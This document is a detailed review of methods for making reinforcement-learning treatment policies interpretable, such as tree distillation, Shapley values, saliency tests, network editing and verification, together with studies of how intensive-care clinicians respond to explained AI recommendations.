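Training a tree directly by reinforcement learning is difficult. *SPOT* (2025) notes that the number of possible trees grows so fast with depth that a computer can try them all only in very small cases. Methods that add one question at a time are faster but can produce a poor tree. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a cautious version that adds a question only if it raises the estimated future reward by enough.

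Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tested a method that refits a tree throughout learning. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, and after 200,000 practice runs the method scored 104 out of 200. They had more success with distillation, in which a simple model learns to imitate a complex one that has already been trained. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

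1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the current policy is the network itself.
2. Look up the network's choice of action in each of those states, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample from all the data, in which a state appears more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample and use it as the current policy in the next round.

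At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation. Running the tree in step 1 is important because a tree that makes a small mistake can reach states the network never visits, and the data would otherwise contain no examples of what to do there. An older algorithm, DAgger, already did this. VIPER's addition is the weighting in step 3:

weight of a state = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value

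In an invented example, the tree may contain only one question, about either blood pressure or lactate.

| Patients | Steps in the data | Q-value of watching | Q-value of the vasopressor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pressure, normal lactate | 60 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 0.5 |
| Normal pressure, high lactate | 20 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 0.2 |
| Low pressure, normal lactate | 5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Low pressure, high lactate | 15 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4 |

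The network recommends watching the patients in the top row and giving everyone else the drug. A tree that tests lactate matches the network in 95 of the 100 steps, and a tree that tests blood pressure matches it in 80, so plain imitation selects the lactate tree. But the lactate tree's five mistakes leave patients with low blood pressure untreated and lose 4 points each, or 20 in total, while the pressure tree's 20 mistakes lose 0.2 points each, or 4 in total. Weighting raises the share of patients with low pressure and normal lactate from 5% of the sample to about 18%, and lowers the share with normal pressure and high lactate from 20% to about 4%, so the fitting procedure now selects the pressure tree.

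In the next round, VIPER would run the pressure tree and record which states follow when the tree leaves patients with high lactate untreated. It would then add any states missing from the table to the data, along with the network's choices for them.

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the video game Pong, using the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final answers) that scored a perfect 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees can still be larger than necessary.

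The method transfers imperfectly to medicine. With 25 doses, the weight compares the best dose with the worst, so a state can receive a large weight because one extreme dose would be disastrous, even if the tree would only confuse two similar doses. The network's Q-values for rarely used doses are also little more than guesses. More seriously, step 1 requires a simulator or real patients. A developer who has only hospital records can look up the network's choices for recorded patients but cannot run the tree to see which states it leads to.

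### Checking and repairing the tree

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can check them quickly. For a simplified Pong with one paddle and a wall, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. Verification software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The team located the part of the tree that chose a clearly bad action and added a question at the top to override it. The software then proved that the repaired tree never loses. All of these checks took under five seconds.

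The network did not lose from that starting position, so the copying had introduced the fault. But the team could not tell whether the network would lose from other positions.

A hospital could not obtain the same proof, because it has no equations for patients as exact as those for the ball's motion. It could still check the policy alone, for example by finding how far a measurement can change before the recommended dose changes. Bastani and colleagues ran this kind of check on the original Pong, for which they had no equations. The check took less than three seconds per state for the tree. For a comparable network, a specialised tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

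### Limiting the policy to decisions that divide doctors

A policy is shorter if it covers only some decisions. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning only for situations in which doctors had treated similar patients differently. In all other situations, the policy follows usual practice. The data came from 15,653 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III with episodes of low blood pressure, and the possible actions were no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor, or both.

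The team first fitted a measure of how similar two patients are, giving more weight to measurements that helped predict the doctors' choice of treatment. An hour in a patient's record became a decision point if at least two treatments were common among very similar patients, with at least 20 such patients receiving each one. The team then grouped the decision points into regions. It split any region in which patients who received different treatments also had clearly different measurements, because those differences could explain the doctors' choices. It also split regions that patients often left and re-entered within three hours. Otherwise the algorithm might have learned to avoid reaching an outcome by keeping a patient moving between the same regions indefinitely.

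This reduced 102,844 hourly records to 19 regions. With so few states, the team could calculate the best policy from a table, without a neural network. It did so for three rewards, based on survival, the estimated risk of death, and blood pressure. All three policies fit on one chart beside the doctors' choices. Other charts give the average measurements in each region and the changes that usually followed each treatment.

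Clinicians who inspected the charts found some of the advice sensible. In one region, blood pressure was only slightly low and the other measurements looked normal. Doctors tended to give a vasopressor there, and the policy rewarded for raising blood pressure also recommended one, but the other two policies recommended no treatment. The clinicians thought doctors might be reacting too readily to blood pressure alone.

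Other advice looked doubtful. In two regions, the policies recommended both fluid and a vasopressor for patients who had already received high doses. Some of these patients also needed a lot of extra oxygen, and more fluid could have entered their lungs. In the two regions with the lowest blood pressure, two of the policies recommended no treatment at all. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients usually did badly whatever treatment they received, so the algorithm found little benefit in treating them. Records of doctors withdrawing care from dying patients could produce the same pattern. In either case, a doctor can see the recommendation on the chart and reject it before a hospital uses the system.

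The inspections also improved the policy. After seeing early versions, clinicians asked for more measurements and for a focus on patients whose mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg. The survival policy's estimated advantage over the doctors then grew from 0.15 to 0.37. The three policies chose only among treatments that doctors often gave, so their effective sample sizes were between 705 and 785, compared with a few hundred or fewer in other recent attempts on the same data.

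Reading the policy could not settle every disagreement. The team checked the doctors' notes for 50 patients whose treatment had differed from the advice, and found general plans, such as reducing the vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for particular treatments. A doctor can easily look up the advice for a region on the chart, but needs a computer to work out which region a patient belongs to, because that depends on a weighted comparison of many measurements.

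### Starting from what doctors already do

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a tree that predicts which treatment doctors will choose. Each leaf, or end point, groups patients whom doctors treat in similar ways. The simplest policy gives every patient the most common treatment in their leaf. Versions closer to current practice choose among the k most common treatments in the same proportions as the doctors did.

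Keeping to common treatments also makes the policy easier to evaluate. Suppose that in every leaf, doctors give treatment A to 50% of patients, B to 30% and C to 20%. With k = 1, the policy always gives A, so only about one ten-step stay in 1,024 matches it throughout. With k = 2, the policy gives A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%, so about one ten-step stay in nine is usable. Each step with A or B multiplies the patient's importance weight by 1.25 instead of 2. The usable stays all have the same weight, about 9, so no single patient dominates the estimate.

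Another version considers the k most common treatments in a leaf and picks the one whose patients had the best recorded outcomes on average. This moves the policy further from current practice and makes the estimate less reliable.

The team tested these policies on sepsis and on rheumatoid arthritis, a long-term disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. The arthritis data covered 1,565 patients and eight types of drug treatment. Most patients stay on the same drug from one visit to the next, so a single tree would repeat many of its questions under each previous drug. The team instead fitted one tree for the first treatment, one for whether the doctor switches drugs, and one for which drug comes next. A reader can see, for example, that patients who switch after taking only a TNF inhibitor, which blocks a protein involved in inflammation, usually move to a combination that includes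 a TNF inhibitor.

The table gives weighted importance sampling estimates, averaged over 50 random splits of the data into training and test patients. Higher values are better.

| Policy | Arthritis: value | Arthritis: effective sample size | Sepsis: value | Sepsis: effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
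| Three most common treatments | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best recorded outcome among those three | 3.2 | 17.1 | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −0.9 | 5.7 | 67.3 | 6.5 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 | 5.3 | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Random treatment has the highest estimate for sepsis, equivalent to about 99% survival, but the effective sample size behind it is less than two patients. Deep Q-learning's estimate is equally weak. Only the policies that follow common treatments have enough data for a meaningful comparison with the doctors.

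In arthritis, always giving the most common treatment lowered the estimated disease score by about 1.8 points on a scale where 10 separates low from moderate disease activity. The advantage in sepsis is less certain. A value of 74.1 corresponds to 87.1% survival, compared with 85.8% under the doctors. The middle half of the 50 estimates ran from 66.8 to 82.9, which includes the doctors' score. For the three most common treatments, the range was 73.7 to 76.6, slightly above the doctors' score.

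Following the majority could help if individual doctors depart from usual practice mainly out of habit or by mistake. But they may also do so because a patient has a complication that the records omit, and this confounding could make the usual treatment look better than it is. Matsson and colleagues assume that the records include every such factor, but acknowledge that this may not be true. Their approach also cannot discover a good treatment that few doctors use, although finding better strategies was a main reason for applying reinforcement learning to sepsis.

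### Offering several treatments

Sometimes several treatments earn nearly the same reward from the algorithm. If two doses give a patient almost the same chance of survival, the clinician may prefer the one with fewer side effects, which the reward doesn't include. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents a method for learning set-valued policies, which return a set of acceptable actions and leave the choice to the clinician.

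The developer decides how much value the policy may give up. If the best dose has a Q-value of 80 and the margin is 5%, the cut-off is 76, so a dose worth 78 is acceptable and one worth 60 is not. But ordinary Q-values assume that every later choice will be the best one. If a doctor loses 5% at each of 18 steps, the final value can fall to 0.95¹⁸, or about 40% of the best possible. Tang and colleagues instead calculate each Q-value on the assumption that the doctor will always make the worst choice the policy allows later on:

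allowed actions = all a for which Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

Here V*(s) is the best possible value in the state and ζ (zeta) is the margin. The 5% limit then applies to the loss over the whole stay. The team proved that its algorithm finds such a policy if rewards are never negative and patients never return to an earlier state. Neither condition holds in the team's sepsis data.

With a margin of 5%, the sepsis policy offered more than one action in half of the 750 states. Healthier patients had more options on average, perhaps because the exact dose matters less when a patient is stable. One evaluation method estimated the value of the best single-action policy at 91.6 and the set-valued policy at 84.3, a loss of 8%. A second method estimated 92.2 and 89.7, a loss of 3%. The doctors' score was 73.1. These estimates assume a fixed random choice within each set, so they exclude any benefit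 from the doctor's own knowledge of the patient.

The estimates also draw on less patient data than it seems. Tang and colleagues report that 2,801 of 4,189 test stays were usable, but they reached that number by giving a 1% probability to actions outside the recommended set. Stays that departed from the advice therefore still counted, but usually for very little.

Some of the sets were strange because the policy rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to no treatment. The team suggested, much as Zhang and colleagues did for their sickest patients, that the outcome may be similar whatever the doctor does. A doctor who saw both options would at least have reason to question them, whereas a policy that returned only one would hide the problem. However, the set does not show why each option qualifies, so this approach works best alongside a readable policy.

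### What readability costs

Most measured comparisons come from simulated games and robots, where researchers can run each policy and record its true score. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied trained networks into decision trees with at most 1,024 leaves.

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
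| Driving a car out of a valley | −101 | −102 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Running on two legs ("half-cheetah") | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees nearly matched the networks on the pole and the car, and did better on the landing task, perhaps because the network had overfitted. On the running and walking tasks they scored about half as much as the networks, probably because these robots must adjust six motors continuously, and a tree can only approximate a smooth movement with many small steps. Bastani and colleagues' tree had scored 4,014 on the running task, against 4,189 for a network, but it had 9,757 nodes.

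Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees by removing the branches that the policy used least. After each cut, they ran the tree again and restored the branches if the score had fallen too far. In a version of the landing task with finer engine control, the full tree scored 237 and one with 32 leaves scored 206, both above the 200 needed to solve the task. But an intermediate tree with 126 leaves scored 164. Scores varied by about 100 points between runs, so part of this difference may be due to chance.

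A small tree may lose more performance when it has to learn from records alone. In a bachelor's thesis, *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, Polenciuc (2025) trained single trees on nine sets of recorded robot movements and compared them with XGBoost models of 1,000 trees each. The XGBoost models averaged 76.8 points. Single trees with at most 8 leaves averaged 8.0, those with at most 32 leaves 10.7, and those with at most 1,024 leaves 29.3. Without a leaf limit, single trees averaged 63.6, but few people could read them.

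Medical decisions may not need such large trees, since a doctor often chooses among a few treatments every few hours or months. Matsson (2025) found in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* that readable models predicted doctors' choices about as well as opaque ones across four clinical tasks, if they included a few simple summaries of the patient's history. For arthritis, a combination of three trees scored 94.9 for predicting treatment, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while a neural network scored 91.8. For sepsis, the network was slightly ahead, at 88.1 against 86.8.

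There is less evidence on whether readable policies treat patients well than on whether they predict what doctors will do. *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) compared two learned policies, a tree policy and a deep policy trained by conservative Q-learning, with a model of the doctors' own choices. Both were estimated to raise blood oxygen more than the doctors' model while using aggressive settings less often. This suggests a readable ventilator policy can be competitive, but the estimates depend on the same kind of hospital records as the sepsis studies.

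### Measuring readability without readers

Counting leaves is a convenient way to measure how readable a tree is, but networks have no leaves. Kohler and colleagues used program length and computing time per action, which apply to both trees and networks. They distilled trained networks into linear formulas, trees of different sizes and small networks, then "unfolded" each policy into a plain list of elementary operations. Without this step, a network would have an unfair advantage in speed, because computers have special routines for doing many multiplications at once.

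The two measures can rank policies differently. A full tree with ten levels of questions contains 1,023 questions, but a reader answers only ten of them to reach a decision. One of the smallest networks in the study had two layers of two units. With four inputs and two possible actions, it has 16 weights, so its whole program is far shorter than the tree's, but it is harder to follow for one patient because every decision uses all 16. No single kind of policy gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task.

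In 2016, Zachary Lipton described a model as simulatable if a person can work through its calculation in a reasonable time. He noted that a deep tree can be less simulatable than a small network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this to VIPER. Software can always list the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action, but people cannot work through the calculation themselves when the tree is deep.

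Size and speed also don't measure how easy the questions are to understand. A doctor can understand "Is the lactate above 4?" more easily than a question about a weighted combination of 20 measurements, though each may count as one step. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree with clear questions may be more readable than a smaller one, and call for studies with human readers to find which measures match people's understanding.

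Even when the questions in a decision tree are clear, the answers may not fully explain an action. Polenciuc's trees used the robot's state, the time, and a target for the reward still to be earned. In one test of a very large tree, lowering the starting target from 0.90 to 0.85 cut the score from 114 to 59, although the tree had not changed. Anyone could trace the path to each action, but to explain why the robot had reached that path, they would also have to reconstruct all the rewards it had received so far.

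## Can a neural network policy be explained after training?

A hospital that uses a neural network instead of a short decision tree, perhaps because the tree gives worse doses, has to rely on post-hoc explanations. Researchers can now explain parts of a trained network, and in some video games they have changed its behaviour by editing the parts they had identified. No method yet fully explains a large policy. The methods also explain different things, and people can easily mistake one kind of explanation for another.

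### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) made such maps for policies that play Atari video games. Their method blurs a small region of the screen, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. Repeating this across the screen produces the map. A developer can do something similar with a patient's record by replacing the lactate reading with a typical value and checking how much the recommended dose changes.

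A saliency map shows which parts of the input a network is sensitive to, but people tend to treat it as showing why the network acts as it does. In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall. Saliency maps can highlight the area around the tunnel, which seems to support the popular explanation that agents learn to aim at it.

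In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested this explanation by changing the game instead of blurring the picture. They moved the whole brick pattern sideways, including the tunnel. If the agent aims at tunnels, the tunnel should be highlighted about as strongly in its new place. But the highlighting weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original highlighting.

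In Amidar, a maze game, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. When the team altered the score in four ways, the agent's play got worse by different amounts, but the maps hardly changed, so they did not show how the score affected the agent. The team also found that an enemy's distance from the player had almost no effect on how strongly the maps highlighted it, although closer enemies had seemed to stand out more.

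These tests covered only two games, but researchers often used saliency maps to explain an agent's behaviour without testing the explanation. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. The team recommends using the maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing these by intervention.

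Such tests are only partly possible in a hospital. Ren and Liao raised the lactate value in a patient's record and found that a sepsis policy lowered the vasopressor dose. But measurements in a real body change together, so a record with one altered value may describe a patient who could not exist, and the network's response may mean little.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a policy's output among its inputs. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings according to each member's contribution. Suppose a policy recommends 0.40 micrograms of vasopressor per kg per minute for a patient with low blood pressure and high lactate. The table uses invented numbers to show the policy's average recommendation for all patients who fit each description.

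| What is known about the patient | Average recommended dose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.20 |
| High lactate | 0.15 |
| Low blood pressure and high lactate | 0.40 |

The contribution of blood pressure depends on whether it is considered before or after lactate. It adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.175. Lactate adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.125. The two values sum to 0.30, which is the whole difference between this patient's dose and the average dose.

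With n inputs, the formula for input i is

φᵢ = sum over C of [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

where C is any group of inputs that leaves out i, |C| is the number of inputs in it, and v(C) is the average output when only those inputs are known. For each input of a sepsis policy with 47 measurements, there are about 70 trillion such groups, so software has to approximate the result.

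A measurement can have a nonzero Shapley value even if the network ignores it. Suppose the network uses only blood pressure, but low pressure and high lactate always occur together. Each then implies the other, so the average recommendation is 0.40 in each of the last three rows. Both measurements get a Shapley value of 0.15, although changing the lactate reading would never change the dose.

Another version of the method fills in unknown measurements while ignoring the known ones. It would correctly give lactate a value of zero, but it has to run the network on combinations that never occur in these patients, such as low pressure with normal lactate. A doctor who reads that lactate contributed 0.15 needs to know which version produced the figure.

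### From Shapley values to a readable rule

Shapley values are local explanations, each covering a single decision. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, present a method, SILVER, that turns them into a readable surrogate policy. It has four steps:

1. Run the trained network and calculate the Shapley values of all inputs in the states it visits.
2. Sort the states into groups with similar Shapley values, one group for each action.
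3. Find states on the border between two groups.
4. Fit a simple formula to those border states, using the original measurements.

For a network that balances a pole on a moving cart, the result was

f = −0.5 × position − 0.687 × speed − 1.09 × angle − rate of tilt − 0.018

The cart moves left if f is above zero and right otherwise. When the pole leans to the right, the angle is positive and makes f negative, so the cart moves right, which brings it back under the pole. Li and colleagues derived formulas from three networks trained with different algorithms, and all three earned the maximum score in ten test runs. When the task was to drive a car out of a valley, two of the formulas did better than their networks and one did slightly worse.

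Both tasks have only two actions and at most four inputs. The team compared the formulas with the original networks, but not with formulas fitted directly to the networks' choices, so the benefit of using Shapley values is unclear.

Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended the method to two Atari games, one with 9 actions and one with 18. With so many actions, a border state may lie near several groups, so the team labelled it with the action the original network chose there. This gave 36 labelled states for building each Ms. Pac-Man surrogate.

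The resulting decision trees are easy to follow but hard to understand. Another network had first compressed the screen into 16 numbers, so a tree may branch on whether "feature 12" is at most 14,173, and nobody knows what feature 12 represents. The team tested the Ms. Pac-Man tree by asking 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to infer which action it would choose. A person can infer the action correctly without learning anything about why the agent turns left.

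The study also shows why a surrogate's score is a poor measure of its faithfulness. One formula chose the same action as its network in 82.9% of Ms. Pac-Man states but played badly. In Road Runner, a tree agreed with its network only 54.7% of the time and earned a higher score. That tree may be worth using as a policy, but it is a poor explanation of the network because it chooses a different action almost half the time.

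### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. An example for a treatment policy might be that the network would have recommended no vasopressor if the patient's mean arterial pressure had been 68 instead of 61. This is much shorter than a list of 47 Shapley values, and a doctor can judge whether the threshold makes sense.

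There are usually many such changes. A lower lactate might also have changed the advice, and a doctor who hears only about blood pressure could wrongly assume that lactate was irrelevant. The statement also describes how the policy responds to a measurement, not the effect of treating the patient. A patient whose pressure was raised to 68 by a drug is not in the same condition as one whose pressure was 68 without it.

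Other counterfactuals change the actions to test whether the patient would have done better. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a method tested on insulin dosing in the UVA/Padova simulator and on landing a simulated spacecraft. Given a sequence of doses, the method uses a learned policy to search for a similar sequence with a higher total reward, penalizing large departures from the original. Developers can keep some decisions fixed, for example by requiring a set dose whenever glucose falls below a threshold.

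The method found better sequences in more than half of the test cases. These sequences can help a developer find weak points in a policy, but they do not explain why the network chose the original doses. They are only as reliable as the simulator that predicts their outcomes.

### Finding the records that matter most

Some explanations concern the data behind a policy's estimated value. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for single recorded steps, or transitions, that have a large effect on the estimate:

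influence of a step = estimate without that step − estimate with all steps

A step's influence is the size of the change in the estimate when that step is removed, divided by the original estimate. Experts are shown any step whose influence exceeds 5%. Recalculating the estimate from scratch for every step would take too long, so formulas derived for several evaluation methods give the exact influence instead.

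The team tried this on 346 intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, whose records contained 6,863 steps. The policy they evaluated did not use deep learning. It recommended the most common treatment among the 50 most similar recorded states. Six steps exceeded the threshold, and removing one of them would have changed the estimate by 29%.

At that step, the patient's blood pressure seemed to drop sharply, but nobody gave treatment. An intensive-care doctor saw that the patient was alert, was passing a normal amount of urine and had stable pressure before and after. The doctor judged the reading to be either a measurement error or a brief, unimportant drop. At another influential step, a patient suddenly got worse but received fluid only in the next interval, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp. After the team corrected both records, neither step was influential.

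The doctor's explanations were plausible, but old records could not confirm them. The method can also miss errors spread across the data. If every record includes readings taken after the treatment, or sicker patients consistently receive more of a drug, each step may have little influence. Gottesman and colleagues say that an evaluation without influential steps can still fail in other ways.

### Looking inside game-playing networks

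Researchers can also study the numbers that a network calculates between its input and its output. If they understand what a part of the network does, they should be able to edit that part and predict how the network's behaviour will change. The best-known tests of this kind used agents trained to play games.

Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied a network that plays CoinRun, a game in which the player avoids enemies and circular saws to reach a coin at the end of each level. In one middle layer, they found combinations of units that responded to objects, including coins, saws and enemies. They then edited the network's weights to make it blind to saws, or to enemies moving left, and tested each version on 10,000 levels.

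| Version | Levels lost to saws | Lost to left-moving enemies | Lost to right-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original network, saws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits mostly had the predicted effects. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the extra losses to right-moving ones. But the network edited to ignore saws still avoided them far more often than the original network did when the saws were invisible. The edited network must have had other ways of detecting saws that the team had not found.

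The team could interpret far fewer features in networks trained on few levels. Two researchers rated between 4% and 53% of features as interpretable after training on 100 levels, and between 70% and 96% after training on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied training data lead to more interpretable features, but they consider this highly unproven. If it also applies to medicine, networks trained on a few similar patients could be especially hard to understand.

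*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was later placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The team found that 11 channels (grids of numbers) about halfway through the network tracked the cheese's position.

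The researchers replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers from other mazes. The most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer often sent the agent towards a location the researchers had chosen. The agent still ignored some targets, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

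Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make it unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a Sokoban agent that had no built-in model for predicting the results of its moves. The researchers searched the network's internal numbers for concepts useful for planning. They found that the network formed plans and that they could steer the agent by altering them. The steering is important evidence that the agent uses these plans, because a network can contain information that it does not use to choose actions.

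As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published comparable edits to the internals of a clinical policy. Such work would be harder because researchers often can't be sure what is wrong with a patient, whereas they can see exactly where the cheese is in the game. They can also test an edited game agent by running it thousands of times, but to test an edited treatment policy this way they would need a realistic simulated patient.

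### Combining explanations with formal verification

Formal verification can calculate the probability that a policy reaches a particular outcome by following every state the policy can reach, as long as the software has an exact model of the environment. Gross and Spieker (2025) use it in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* to choose which states to study. They then measure how strongly each pair of units in the network rises and falls together across those states. These correlations form a co-activation graph, and an algorithm originally developed to rank web pages identifies the best-connected units.

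In one test, a simulated taxi was certain to complete two jobs. The passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs ranked highest in the graph as important inputs. When the researchers cut the connections from those inputs, the probability of completing both jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, as if the taxi were choosing one of four destinations at random. This supports the ranking of the inputs, but it does not test the units deeper in the network, where two units could be correlated without either affecting the other.

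In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied verification to a neural network that chooses sepsis treatments. The simulator was built from about 17,000 patient records, with 716 groups of similar patients and the usual 25 dose combinations. The network first learned to copy the best possible policy for this simulator, then continued training under a rule that replaced any worse action. Its simulated patients survived 87.5% of the time, the highest rate any policy could achieve in the simulator. The worst possible policy would have achieved 63.3%.

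Gross then removed the network's 47 inputs one at a time and recalculated survival. Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours lowered survival by far the most. In a separate test, Gross shuffled each input's values between states and checked whether the chosen action changed. The previous fluid dose ranked as most important in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, a problem that its perfect survival score did not reveal.

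The finding should be interpreted cautiously because the network receives the average measurements of a patient group. The "previous dose" is therefore what doctors had typically given to patients in that group, and may differ from what the policy has just given. With only 716 groups, the network may have used the previous dose largely as a label to tell them apart. That would still be a serious weakness with real patients, whose previous doses would not identify their condition as clearly. Gross also stresses that the simulator is a benchmark for algorithms and should not guide medical practice.

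### Why one step is not enough

An explanation of a single action can be accurate without revealing the action's goal. In ordinary levels of the game CoinRun, the coin is at the far right, so an agent that runs right could be trying to collect the coin or to reach the end of the level. Researchers trained agents on these levels, then moved the coin, and found that the agents often ran past it to the end. A list of the objects that affected each move would not have shown which goal the agent had learned.

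The same problem can arise in treatment. A policy might give fluid now because this usually allows a lower vasopressor dose eight hours later. A Shapley explanation could correctly show that low urine output raised the fluid dose but leave out the later vasopressor reduction. The Q-value includes later rewards but combines them into one number, so a doctor cannot tell which future benefit the fluid is meant to bring or what risk it carries in the meantime.

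Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, try to show more of the sequence of actions. They train one network to estimate the future reward of each action and another to estimate its future risk. They also group similar states and draw a diagram of the groups, with arrows showing the policy's actions and the probability of moving from one group to the next. In their user study on simulated tasks, people understood the agents better with such diagrams than with explanations of single actions. Adding the reward and risk estimates left comprehension about the same but gave developers more help in finding and fixing unsafe behaviour.

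Verification can also describe whole courses of treatment. In Gross's simulator, about 22% of patients survived without the policy giving them any fluid or vasopressor, while 54% at some point received the maximum fluid dose with no vasopressor. A doctor could question such a pattern even if each dose had a sensible explanation. But the percentages depend on the simulator's estimates of how patients respond.

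## Do explanations help clinicians reject unsafe advice?

A clinician may use an explanation of a treatment policy to decide, within a few minutes, whether to follow a recommendation for one patient. A group of experts may also spend weeks using explanations to audit the whole policy across many cases before a hospital installs it. Nearly all experiments with clinicians have tested the first use. Explanations often made clinicians more confident, but there is little evidence that they helped clinicians tell good advice from bad.

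### Do explanations change prescriptions?

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for 16 sepsis cases shown on a computer. Each doctor saw some cases with no extra information, some with other doctors' prescriptions, some with the AI Clinician's recommendation, and some with that recommendation and an explanation that ranked the patient's measurements by importance. The table shows how far the average prescription moved from the doses doctors chose with no extra information.

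| Extra information | Change in fluid (mL per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI Clinician's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI Clinician's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The advice changed what doctors prescribed, but the explanation had no further effect. Doctors spent an average of 83 seconds on cases with an explanation and 79 seconds on cases with the advice alone, so they probably did not study the explanation for long. Several commented that the measurements it listed made no physiological sense. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice. The study did not separate safe advice from unsafe, so it measured how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether that influence was good.

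In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from old records. The first patient came with no advice. The other three each came with a recommendation from a rebuilt AI Clinician, shown alone for the second patient, with a chart of Shapley values for the third, and with a comparison of five treatments for the fourth. The team chose moments when the system's recommendation differed from what doctors usually did.

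On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the Shapley chart than as plain text, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time regardless of how the advice was presented, compared with 33% when they had not seen it. The study had only 24 decisions per display, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The fixed order also makes it hard to separate the effect of a display from that of practice.

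The Shapley chart explained why the AI Clinician had placed the patient in a particular group, but not why the recommended dose was best for that group. A doctor who agreed with the grouping could still be unable to check the dose.

The clinicians' comments revealed differences in how they used the advice that a study recording only acceptance or rejection would miss. Seven ignored the advice throughout, two accepted at least part of it every time, and three accepted or rejected all of it, depending on the patient. The other twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, or by giving the fluid first and waiting a couple of hours to see whether the patient needed the drug.

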